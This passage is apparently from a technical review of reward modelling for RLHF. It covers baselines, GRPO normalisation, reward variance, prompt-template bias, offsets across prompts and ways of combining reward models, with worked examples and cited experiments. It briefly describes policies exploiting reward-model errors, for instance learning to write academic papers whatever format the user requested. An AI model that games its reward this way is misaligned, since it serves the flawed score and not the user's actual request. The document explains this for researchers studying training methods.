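Once the value model has learned a prompt's average score, which includes the prompt's offset, the advantages no longer contain that offset. Until then, the offset adds noise. Normalising the reward model's overall level gives the value model less to learn, but it still has to learn how the level differs between prompts.

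Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove scale, since doubling every score doubles every advantage. Developers often divide the advantages by their standard deviation over the whole batch, which removes a factor common to all prompts. If the KL penalty is part of the token rewards, as in InstructGPT, the division scales the reward and the penalty equally, so the balance that β sets between them doesn't change. Dividing after subtracting the baseline also avoids the problem with France and the poems, because the baseline has already removed the offsets.

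### Shaping can help or mislead

Potential shaping behaves like a baseline that varies from token to token. When gamma is 1, it lowers the total remaining reward after text s by Φ(s), whichever token comes next. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected gradient stays the same when each token's update uses all the remaining rewards, so shaping changes only the noise in the gradient.

PPO often uses generalised advantage estimation, which replaces part of the remaining reward with the value model's forecasts. Shaping can then be harmful if the value model is untrained. In the France example, if Φ is 5 at the prompt, 1 after "Paris" and 10 after "Probably", the first-token rewards become −4 for "Paris" and 5 for "Probably". If the value model outputs zero everywhere and PPO uses one-step advantage estimates, training pushes the policy toward "Probably", which leads to the worse answer. A trained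 value model would forecast a further 2 after "Paris" and −8 after "Probably", which brings the totals to −2 and −3 and puts "Paris" ahead.

A good potential speeds up learning. The ideal one is the optimal value of each state, because each reward then immediately reflects how much worse the action is than the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* tested this with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in 100 environments. The algorithm learned faster from rewards shaped this way than from the true rewards, although both have the same best policies.

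### GRPO's group mean and standard deviation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, does without a value model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives every token of response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose that four responses to one prompt score 0, 3, 4 and 7. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5.

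| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4, 7 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −3.5, −0.5, 0.5, 3.5 | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 |
| 10, 13, 14, 17 | 13.5 | 2.5 | −3.5, −0.5, 0.5, 3.5 | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 |
| 0, 6, 8, 14 | 7 | 5 | −7, −1, 1, 7 | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 |
| 0, 0.03, 0.04, 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.025 | −0.035, −0.005, 0.005, 0.035 | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 |

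Subtracting the mean reward removes any prompt offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any scale. GRPO does both separately for each prompt, so it discards differences in scale between prompts, which could have been inferred from the comparisons. Training therefore reinforces or discourages the four responses with nearly equal rewards in the last row as strongly as the four with very unequal rewards in the first.

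The division also affects the KL penalty, which GRPO usually keeps outside the advantages as a separate term with a fixed weight β. Write σ for the standard deviation of the scores for one prompt. With a large group, the gradient for that prompt is

(1/σ) ∇E[r] − β ∇KL = (1/σ) ( ∇E[r] − βσ ∇KL ).

The expression in brackets is the gradient of the ordinary KL-regularised objective with βσ in place of β. If β is 0.1, the effective KL weight is 0.25 for the prompt in the first row and 0.0025 for the prompt in the last row. The KL penalty therefore constrains the policy least on prompts where the choice of response matters least. The weight also changes during training, because σ depends on which responses the policy currently produces.

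When a prompt has only two possible responses, the size of the reward gap between them has no effect. If B leads A by g points and has probability p, then σ is g√(p(1 − p)), so dividing by σ cancels g. For example, if B's reference probability is 0.2 and β is 2, training that starts from the reference policy settles with B at 0.409, whether B leads by 0.01 or by 100. The KL-regularised optimum puts B at 0.201 for a lead of 0.01 and at almost 1 for a lead of 100.

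### The objection to dividing by the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation on other grounds. They study training on maths questions, where a program scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, and they leave out the KL term. If the model almost always or almost never answers a question correctly, the rewards for that question have a low standard deviation, so dividing by it gives the question more weight. They call this a question-level difficulty bias.

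*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the exact weight for large groups. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, GRPO weights a small improvement in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. Both averages are highest when the model answers every question correctly, so the choice between them changes only how the model improves on its way there. If the model cannot learn to answer every question, the choice may also affect which questions it ends up better at.

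As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also drops GRPO's division by response length. Dividing by length weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, which tends to make wrong answers longer. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Dr. GRPO substantially shortened incorrect responses while maintaining accuracy. Because it removes both divisions and the clearest gain is in length, the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of the standard deviation alone.

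The group mean is not quite a proper baseline either, because it includes the response being judged. RLOO leaves that response out and uses the mean of the others. In the first row of the table, the best response beats the group mean by 3.5 and the mean of the other three by 4.67. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that for a group of J responses, the second number is J/(J − 1) times the first. This factor is the same for every response and prompt, so it only changes the step size.

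*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes a distortion that dividing by the standard deviation does not correct. A group of all-correct or all-wrong answers has no differences to learn from, so only mixed groups contribute. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and the group has four answers. A mixed group contains at least one correct answer, so its mean reward is at least 0.25 and averages 0.29, well above the model's true rate of 0.10. The advantage of a correct answer is therefore too small on hard questions and too large on easy enough ones.

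For a reward model fitted to comparisons, dropping the division restores the same β for every prompt, but it also makes the overall scale of the scores matter again.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

The spread that GRPO divides by also determines how fast other policy gradient methods learn. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over a policy's responses to a prompt. It is low when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses that the policy is likely to produce.

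The gradient of the expected score is the covariance between the score and ∇ log π. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so low score variance means a small gradient. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient also doesn't grow quickly once training begins. By their Theorem 1, the time needed to raise any expected reward, including the true one, by a given amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

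Multiplying every score by a constant c multiplies the variance by c², so some of the effect of variance is only scale. Variance can also differ between reward functions with the same range and the same ranking. Suppose the policy produces two responses with probability 0.495 each and a third with probability 0.01. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 have a variance of 0.27, while scores of 0, 0.01 and 2 have a variance of 0.04. Accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, is the same for both sets of scores. Noisy comparisons can distinguish them because people would prefer the second response to the first 73% of the time under the first set and 50% under the second.

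By Theorem 2, for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly by favouring a single good response. By Theorem 3, which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy, because a model may give clearly different rewards to one policy's likely responses but similar rewards to another's. Both theorems assume exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for each response.

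Razin and colleagues took an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and used it to label the comparisons. They trained five reward models on data in which between 0% and 100% of the prompts had responses from the starting policy and the rest had responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They built a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on one scale, then used each to train an ordinary language model with 2.8 billion parameters by RLOO.

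| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 100% from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

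Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

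These correlations come from only six reward models, and the squeezed one was designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so those five alone could not show which of the two mattered.

Even where learned models gave a head start, the true reward levelled off sooner under them with longer training and sometimes fell, because the policy exploited their errors. Policies trained with more accurate models typically reached a given true reward while diverging less from the starting policy. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, the one that scored lowest on a standard accuracy benchmark had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but not in the true reward.

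GRPO's division by the standard deviation counteracts part of the slowdown, since it turns the covariance in the gradient into a correlation, which does not shrink with the spread of the scores. But if the scores for a prompt differ only because of errors in the reward model, the division enlarges those errors too.

### Prompt-template bias

Subtracting a baseline removes an offset only if every response to the prompt shares it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model can also attach the offset to the response. The model reads prompt and response as one text, and if every response to a request for an academic paper is an academic paper, it can't learn from the data whether a high offset belongs to the request or to the format. They call the result prompt-template bias.

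Suppose the network gives a high offset to academic papers and a low one to briefs. Comparisons between two papers, or between two briefs, cannot reveal this. During reinforcement learning, the policy may answer a request for a brief with a paper on the right subject. If that paper keeps the high offset, it scores higher than a brief, and the policy learns to write papers whatever the user asks for. One comparison between a paper and a brief for the same prompt would reveal the error, so the data leave this offset unconstrained only because they lack such pairs.

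In one example, a prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model gave a technical article −3.01 and an advertisement −3.15, so the wrong format won. Wang and colleagues' method, Prompt Bias Calibration, adds an output C(x) at the last token of the prompt and a penalty to the usual loss:

( r(x, y₁) − C(x) )² + ( r(x, y₂) − C(x) )².

This trains C(x) to match the average score for the prompt, and the method subtracts C(x) from the score before reinforcement learning. The calibrated model scored the advertisement −4.19 and the article −5.76.

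Subtracting C(x) cannot have caused this reversal. The network computes C(x) before it processes the response, so the subtraction shifts all scores for the prompt equally and does not change their ranking. Any improvement in the ranking must come from how the penalty affects the network during training, which includes pulling the two scores toward each other. If C(x) lies halfway between them, the penalty is half the square of their gap.

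Wang and colleagues got mixed results when they trained Llama-2-7b with PPO on several reward models. Compared with ordinary RLHF, calibration raised the score on DROP, a reading test, from 29.5 to 31.6 and the score on TruthfulQA from 36.6 to 38.5. It left MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 43.8 and lowered BIG-Bench Hard from 31.7 to 31.0. On a benchmark for reward models, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 89.7% to 74.0%. On MT-Bench, a conversation test, the average score was 3.09 for ordinary RLHF, 2.98 for calibration alone and 3.67 for a version that also corrects for response length. None of these tests directly measures whether the policy follows the requested format, and the evidence on that is mainly examples and average scores by format. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the added penalties reduce the reward model's accuracy and that they have no proof that it ranks mismatched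 responses correctly.

### When a shift changes the best policy

The offsets so far apply once per response, but a constant added at every step can change which policy is best. In the earlier example with a one-step and a three-step route, subtracting 1 per step made the shorter route best. Adding a constant can make a longer route best. Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 per step, without discounting, and can reach its goal in 3 steps or in 10. The routes earn −3 and −10, so the shorter one is best. If we add 2 to every step's reward, they earn 3 and 10, so the longer one is best.

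Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes the difference in total reward between routes of n and m steps by c(n − m), so it is harmless if every episode has the same length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* suggests that this partly explains why researchers often make all episodes the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did.

Normalising the learned rewards to a mean of zero determines their offset, but it doesn't recover the right one. If every step has a reward of −1, subtracting the mean makes every reward zero, and the agent has no incentive to finish.

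Without discounting, the effect can be more drastic. If an agent can repeat a loop whose rewards add up to more than zero, it can earn unlimited return by never finishing. If every loop adds up to less than zero, it does best to finish eventually, even when the task calls for carrying on. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* tested this in small grid worlds by using the same learned function in two ways. One method treated the function's outputs as rewards and planned ahead. The other took the action with the highest output in each state, a choice that doesn't change if a constant is added to every output. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the total reward of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better.

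One remedy is to have each finished episode continue in a state where nothing happens and every step earns zero. A clip of fixed length can then include some of these empty steps. Adding 2 to the reward for each real step, but not for the empty ones, changes the comparison between a clip that ends early and one that doesn't, so people's choices give evidence about the constant.

This problem mostly doesn't arise for language models, even though their responses vary in length, because developers give one score for the whole response. An offset of 2 adds 2 to the score whether the response has 10 tokens or 1,000. The problem would return if developers scored each reply in a conversation and maximised the sum, since a positive offset would favour longer conversations and a negative one shorter ones.

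### A fixed score for unfinished responses

An offset can also change the best policy for a language model if it applies to only some responses. Training usually limits response length, and a response that reaches the limit stops mid-sentence. Suppose developers discourage this by giving every unfinished response a fixed score of −1 instead of the reward model's score.

If three finished responses to a prompt score 2, 3 and 4, and an unfinished one gets a fixed score of −1, the unfinished one ranks last. Comparisons within the prompt don't depend on the reward model's offset for that prompt, so the offset could just as well be 6 lower. The finished responses would then score −4, −3 and −2, and the unfinished one, still at −1, would rank first. Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, doesn't correct this. The mean is −2.5, so the unfinished response has a positive advantage, and the policy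 learns to keep writing until it reaches the length limit.

A fixed score of −1 therefore penalises an unfinished response only if finished responses to the same prompt tend to score above −1. InstructGPT's normalisation makes such scores more likely by setting the average demonstration to zero, but scores for individual prompts can still be far from that average. Developers can avoid the problem by scoring the unfinished response a fixed amount below the lowest-scoring finished response to the same prompt. With a deduction of 3, the unfinished response scores −1 in the first case and −7 in the second. The effect of the deduction still depends on the reward scale, because 3 points is a heavy penalty if responses usually differ by 1 and a light one if they differ by 30.

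## Comparing scores across prompts and combining reward models

Policy training compares responses to one prompt at a time, so a prompt offset does no lasting harm. But developers also use reward models to compare responses to different prompts. They may score a large pool of responses and keep the highest-scoring ones as training data, or discard every response below a fixed score. When they add or average the scores of several reward models, the scale of each model's scores also matters.

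### How offset and scale change the outcome

In the earlier example, the two answers about France scored 3 and 2, and the two poems scored 1 and −1. A developer who keeps the best half of these four responses keeps both answers. A second reward model that scores every poem 10 points higher fits the same comparisons equally well, but would lead the developer to keep both poems instead. A fixed threshold has the same problem. With a cutoff of 1.5, only the answers pass under the first model, but all four responses pass under the second.

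Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores accuracy, and a developer adds their scores to choose between responses A and B to the same prompt.

| | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Sum | Accuracy, tripled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | 0 | **3** | 0 | **3** |
| Response B | 2 | 0.5 | **2.5** | 1.5 | **3.5** |

With the original scores, A wins. If the accuracy judges had been three times as consistent (λ = 3 instead of 1), the accuracy model would have learned a gap of 1.5 instead of 0.5, and B would win, even though the true difference in accuracy is the same. Averaging the two models' scores instead of adding them halves both sums, so the winner in each case stays the same.

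Offsets don't affect this choice, because adding 10 to both accuracy scores raises both sums by 10. They do matter if the developer combines the scores non-linearly, such as by taking the lower of the two as a precaution. The lower scores are originally 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so B wins. After adding 10 to both accuracy scores, the lower scores are 3 for A and 2 for B, so A wins.

Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation before adding them doesn't reliably fix the scale. If the scores come from many prompts, the standard deviation includes the variation in offsets between prompts, so a model whose offsets vary widely gets too little weight.

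### Measuring selection across prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to measure how well a reward model selects responses from many prompts at once. The protocol takes a pool of responses, a reward model's scores for them, and an outside measure of quality such as human ratings. It keeps a fixed share of the responses, usually the top-scoring 30%, and reports their average quality. It separately reports how often the model correctly orders two responses to the same prompt. To estimate uncertainty, it resamples the prompts many times and repeats the selection each time.

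If a change to the scores turns the kept set A into a set B of the same size, the change in average quality is

U(B) − U(A) = share of the set exchanged × (average quality of the responses that enter − average quality of those that leave).

The main test data are 378 prompts from the validation part of HelpSteer, with four responses each. One person rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. For each of six released reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski worked out the best set of responses it could have kept without changing its order within any prompt. Distributing the selection better across prompts would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points, and perfect ordering within prompts would then have added only 0.04 to 0.06. These figures are upper limits because they treat every rating as correct, but they suggest that poor comparisons across prompts lower the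 average rating far more than poor ordering within prompts.

### Training with correct, permuted and omitted means

With ratings, developers can train a reward model to minimise the squared difference between its scores and the ratings. For a prompt with n responses, let eⱼ be the score of response j minus its rating. The average squared error has two parts:

(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

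Here ē is the average error, r̄ the average score and h̄ the average rating. A prompt offset raises every error and the average error by the same amount, so it leaves the first part unchanged. Only the second part, which compares the two averages, gives any evidence about the offset.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models under three conditions. The first used both parts of the loss. The second also used both, but randomly swapped the average ratings between prompts. The third dropped the second part of the loss, so the loss constrained the offsets no more than the Bradley–Terry loss does. All three conditions used the same base models, training data, number of updates and five random seeds. They trained the models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and tested them on 1,123 others.

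| Model size | Average ratings used | Average rating of the kept 30% | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Permuted | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Omitted | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Permuted | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Omitted | 3.202 | 74.2% |

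Random selection gave an average of 2.85, and selecting by the ratings themselves gave 3.81. For the larger model, using the correct averages raised the result by 0.118 points compared with omitting them (interval 0.072 to 0.160), which increased the advantage over random selection by about a third. The correct averages gave better results than both alternatives for every seed at both sizes.

The models trained without averages were the most accurate within prompts, but they kept worse responses than the models trained with correct averages. Choosing a model by within-prompt accuracy would therefore have selected a worse filter. The permuted condition shows that the extra loss term is not enough without correct averages. When the targets are random, the best prediction for any prompt is the overall average, so the term pushes all prompts toward that average.

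### Subtracting the average of reference responses

The six released models have 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their developers trained three on pairwise preferences and three on ratings. To find out whether differences in the models' score levels between prompts were useful, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used two small language models to generate twelve reference responses to each HelpSteer prompt. They then subtracted the average score of a prompt's references from the score of each response to that prompt. This doesn't change how a model ranks responses to the same prompt.

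If the levels were arbitrary, removing them should have improved the selection. Instead, all six models kept worse responses.

| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating kept, original scores | Change after subtraction | Share of the set exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
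| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

For the first model, the responses that entered the set had an average rating of 2.65 and those that left had 3.31, so the change is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. For all six models, the subtraction shifted the selection from prompts whose responses people had rated highly toward prompts with poorly rated ones.

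The loss appeared at every share of responses kept, from 10% to 70%. It also appeared when two chat models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, gave the ratings. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions, the share of kept responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On summaries of news articles, quality fell clearly for four of the six reward models, and one showed a tiny, uncertain gain. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used ratings from half of the HelpSteer prompts to choose how much of the reference average to subtract on the other half, and the best amount was almost always zero.

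The result is surprising for the models trained on pairs. Their training loss does not depend on the prompt offsets, yet two of them had the largest drops in performance when the subtraction removed those offsets.

However, the reference average reflects the quality of the reference responses as well as an arbitrary offset. If small language models answer an easy question well and a hard one badly, subtracting their average score also removes this real difference, so a response to the hard question only has to beat a bad answer to get a high score. The experiment therefore shows that the level of the scores carries useful information, but not that the offsets are correct. The loss also varied with the language models that wrote the references, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski caution that no set of references isolates a pure prompt component.

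### Where the useful information may come from

Comparisons within prompts can indirectly affect the overall level of each prompt's scores, because the network uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose a reward model learns from such comparisons to subtract 1 point for each factual error. Two answers to an easy question contain 0 and 1 errors, and two answers to a hard one contain 3 and 4. The model scores them 0, −1, −3 and −4, so both easy answers score higher than both hard ones. Adding 3 points to both hard answers would fit the comparisons equally well, but nothing in the comparisons trains the network to make that adjustment.

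In this account, when a feature differs between responses to the same prompt, the comparisons determine its weight, and the network then applies that weight across prompts.

A test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fits this explanation. They replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction and scored the responses again. The correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts, depending on the model, and between −0.03 and 0.15 with the generic instruction. Most of the useful information therefore comes from scoring the response together with its prompt, not from the response's style alone.

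Training on ratings is another possible source, since ratings do determine the level of the scores. Some of the six models were also trained on HelpSteer data. But the Tulu 3 model was trained on pairs, and its developers document no use of HelpSteer or its successor, HelpSteer2. It still lost 0.15 points when the reference average was subtracted.

Much of the variation in reward scores between prompts is not useful. On HelpSteer, differences between prompts account for 45% to 65% of the variance in the scores of eighteen released models, compared with 26% of the variance in human ratings. On HelpSteer2, they account for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six main models' scores and almost none in the ratings. Subtracting each prompt's average score on HelpSteer2 slightly raised the correlation with the ratings for four of the six models and lowered it for two. These averages can help a developer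 find good responses only if response quality differs from prompt to prompt.

Fixed thresholds also transfer poorly to new data. A threshold that kept 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Different language models wrote the HelpSteer2 responses, so some of the increase may reflect better responses.

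Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge several other limits. The tests on summaries and instruction following change the subject, the source of the responses and the measure of quality all at once, so they cannot isolate the effect of any one. The permuted and omitted conditions used training settings chosen for the correct averages. Better selection also has not been shown to improve a model trained on the selected data. In a preliminary test, they trained language models with DPO on data filtered with original or centred scores and found no difference, but the judges were too inconsistent to show that the models were equally good.

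### Choosing a zero and measuring one

InstructGPT's normalisation and subtracting a reference average both set a zero point for the scores. DPO's standard form sets one for each prompt by fixing Z(x) at 1. These conventions pick one of the many reward functions that fit the comparisons, but they are not evidence that a score of 2 means the same for an answer to a question as for a poem.

Adding 10 to the scores of all responses to one prompt tests whether that prompt's offset is measured or is only a convention. If the model still predicts the same data, those data cannot determine the offset.

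| Added to comparisons within prompts | Would the data reveal a prompt offset? | What it determines | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen zero | No | Nothing new | The zero means the same for every prompt |
| Signals of preference strength | No | Relative sizes of score gaps | Stronger preferences give stronger signals |
| Comparisons across prompts | Yes | Offsets between linked prompts | People can compare responses to different requests |
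| Ratings | Yes | Offsets and the unit of the scores | Raters use the scale in the same way for every prompt |
| A threshold that responses pass or fail | Yes | Offsets | The standard is the same for every prompt |

Kaufmann and colleagues use signals of preference strength, which can help set the scale of the scores. Response times could show that labellers are more consistent about medical answers than about poems, but only if response times reflect preference strength in the same way for both.

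### Comparisons across prompts

Comparing responses to different prompts, such as an answer about France and a poem, connects the prompts' components in the comparison graph and fixes the offset between their scores. Linking a thousand prompts takes 999 such comparisons, each repeated often enough to estimate its choice probability. Only one constant then remains undetermined for the whole dataset.

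Comparisons across prompts have to supplement the ones within prompts. Suppose people compare only the first answer with the first poem and the second answer with the second poem. The comparison graph still has two components, and the data no longer show which answer or which poem is better. A network can rank the two answers or the two poems only by generalising from features that the responses share.

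Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, nevertheless found that training on pairs of responses drawn at random from the whole dataset worked better than training on pairs from the same prompt. They trained reward models on 40,000 simulated comparisons of responses from six language models. They tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 responses to each prompt.

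They attribute the gain to greater variety in the pairs. Two responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, so the label is close to random. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, training on same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, the advantage of cross-prompt pairs shrank.

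The experiment does not show that the offsets improved, because picking the best response to a prompt doesn't depend on them. The labels came from another reward model, with simulated mistakes. If that model learned only from pairs within prompts, its preferences between responses to different prompts depend on its own offsets, and the new model learns those offsets. Human labelers would have a harder task, such as judging whether a good poem is better than a fairly good answer about France, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether people do this consistently.

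### Ratings and thresholds

A rating is direct evidence of a score's level. If the average score for a prompt matches the average rating, adding c to every score for that prompt raises the average squared error by c². Ratings also fix the unit, because doubled scores would no longer match them.

The information about which prompts have better responses comes from the ratings, not the choice of loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested them on HelpSteer. Training on the ratings with a squared-error loss gave a kept set with an average rating of 3.22, compared with 3.04 for the Bradley–Terry loss. Another model used the same squared-error loss, but its targets were 1 for every preferred response and 0 for every rejected one. Its kept set averaged only 3.05. Those targets average one half for every prompt, so they contain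 no information about how prompts differ in response quality.

However, most of the advantage over the Bradley–Terry loss must have another cause. Omitting the average ratings leaves the offsets unconstrained, yet it lowered the result only from 3.22 to 3.16. Other possible causes are that the ratings also show how large the gap between two responses is, and that the settings for the two losses were tuned separately.

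Ratings help compare scores across prompts only if a 3 for one prompt means the same as a 3 for another. Ratings in HelpSteer2 barely differ between prompts, which might mean that the responses were equally good for every prompt, or that raters judged each response relative to the other response to the same prompt. Comparing the two HelpSteer datasets cannot show which explanation is right, because they differ in their responses, raters and procedures.

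A threshold asks less of the rater, who only has to decide whether a response is good enough. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two thresholds because their reward model learns two numbers for each response. One is the average reward r, and the other is a standard deviation s that represents disagreement between people. The probability of preferring the first of two responses is

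Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Adding a constant to every r leaves this unchanged, and so does multiplying every r and s by the same positive number. If people compare responses only within prompts, the constant and the multiplier can both differ from prompt to prompt.

The probability that a response passes a threshold τ is Φ((r − τ)/s). Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes them with probabilities 0.933 and 0.691. On the normal curve these correspond to 1.5 and 0.5, so

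(r + 1)/s = 1.5 and (r − 1)/s = 0.5.

The only solution is r = 2 and s = 2. The lower threshold alone would also allow r = 0.5 and s = 1. If s were fixed and known, like the spread of the noise in the Bradley–Terry model, one threshold would be enough. Whether a response passes is measured, although the values −1 and 1 are still a convention.

Fang and colleagues obtained their labels by scoring responses with an existing reward model or with DeepSeek models as judges, then setting the thresholds at two quantiles of those scores. On one dataset, labels from the existing reward model raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, from 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to 82.1%. On a second benchmark, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 56.3%. Neither result measures whether scores are comparable across prompts. The labels also transfer the stronger model's judgement, which alone could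 explain the gain, and any errors in that model's offsets.

### Transforming rewards before adding them

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose a zero for each prompt and also change how high scores count. They pick a reference response for each prompt and replace the score r(x, y) with

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) ),

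where r_ref(x) is the score of the reference. A prompt offset raises both scores equally and cancels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, u is the logarithm of the probability that people prefer the response to the reference.

The transformation limits the reward for improving a response that is already good. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β at 1, the best policy multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10 if the scores are untransformed, and by 1.01 if they are transformed.

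The transformation also changes what a sum of rewards means. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum of two transformed rewards is the log-probability that a response beats the reference on both properties, if the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and response. Wang and colleagues give an example with two responses.

| | Beats the reference on property 1 | Beats the reference on property 2 | Sum of raw score gaps | Probability of both |
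|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Second response | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The raw sums are equal, because a very high score on one property makes up for a poor one on the other. After the transformation, the first response scores clearly higher.

Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to be both helpful and harmless. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both properties. Models trained on the sum of transformed scores succeeded more often than those trained on the best weighted sum of raw scores, at every distance from the original model.

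They also tested the two steps separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference score alone did not change the results, as expected for a prompt offset under the KL-regularised objective. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference gave worse results than the raw scores. The log-sigmoid is non-linear and treats high and low scores differently, so arbitrary offsets then affect what the policy learns. These tests used PPO. GRPO, which developers have since adopted widely, subtracts an average for each prompt, but it does so after the reward is computed, so it cannot remove an offset from inside the log-sigmoid.

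Researchers still have to choose the reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they estimated the score that 85% of the original model's responses to the prompt fall below. This judges a response against what the model usually writes, so a poor answer to a hard question can count as good. They used lower references when combining the two properties, reasoning that pursuing both goals at once is harder and so keeps the transformed rewards from levelling off too early. A property with a lower reference stops influencing the policy sooner, so setting the references has the same role as weighting the models in an ordinary sum.

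The transformation does not remove differences in scale either. When a response scores well below the reference, log σ(z) is almost equal to z. A response 5 points below the reference gets −5.01, and doubling the reward model's scale changes this to −10.00. A model whose labellers were more consistent can therefore still dominate the sum when responses are bad.

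## Limited data and responses that were never compared

Comparing responses to the same prompt does not determine the prompt offset, no matter how many responses people compare. That requires ratings or comparisons across prompts. A finite dataset also leaves other things undetermined that more data would help settle. Suppose ten people compare responses A and B, and nobody looks at response C. More comparisons of A and B would improve the estimate of their gap but give no evidence about C. A few comparisons of B and C would place C relative to both.

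In each case several reward models fit the data equally well. A developer whose reward models disagree therefore has to work out whether to collect more answers, new responses or another kind of feedback.

### Labels that all agree

Datasets often contain only one judgment per pair of responses. With a single judgment, or several that agree, the loss for the pair is −log σ(g), where g is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's. The loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2 and 0.0067 at a gap of 5, and it keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. When people disagree, the best gap is finite. If three out of four choose response A, the loss is lowest when A's reward is higher by log 3, or about 1.1.

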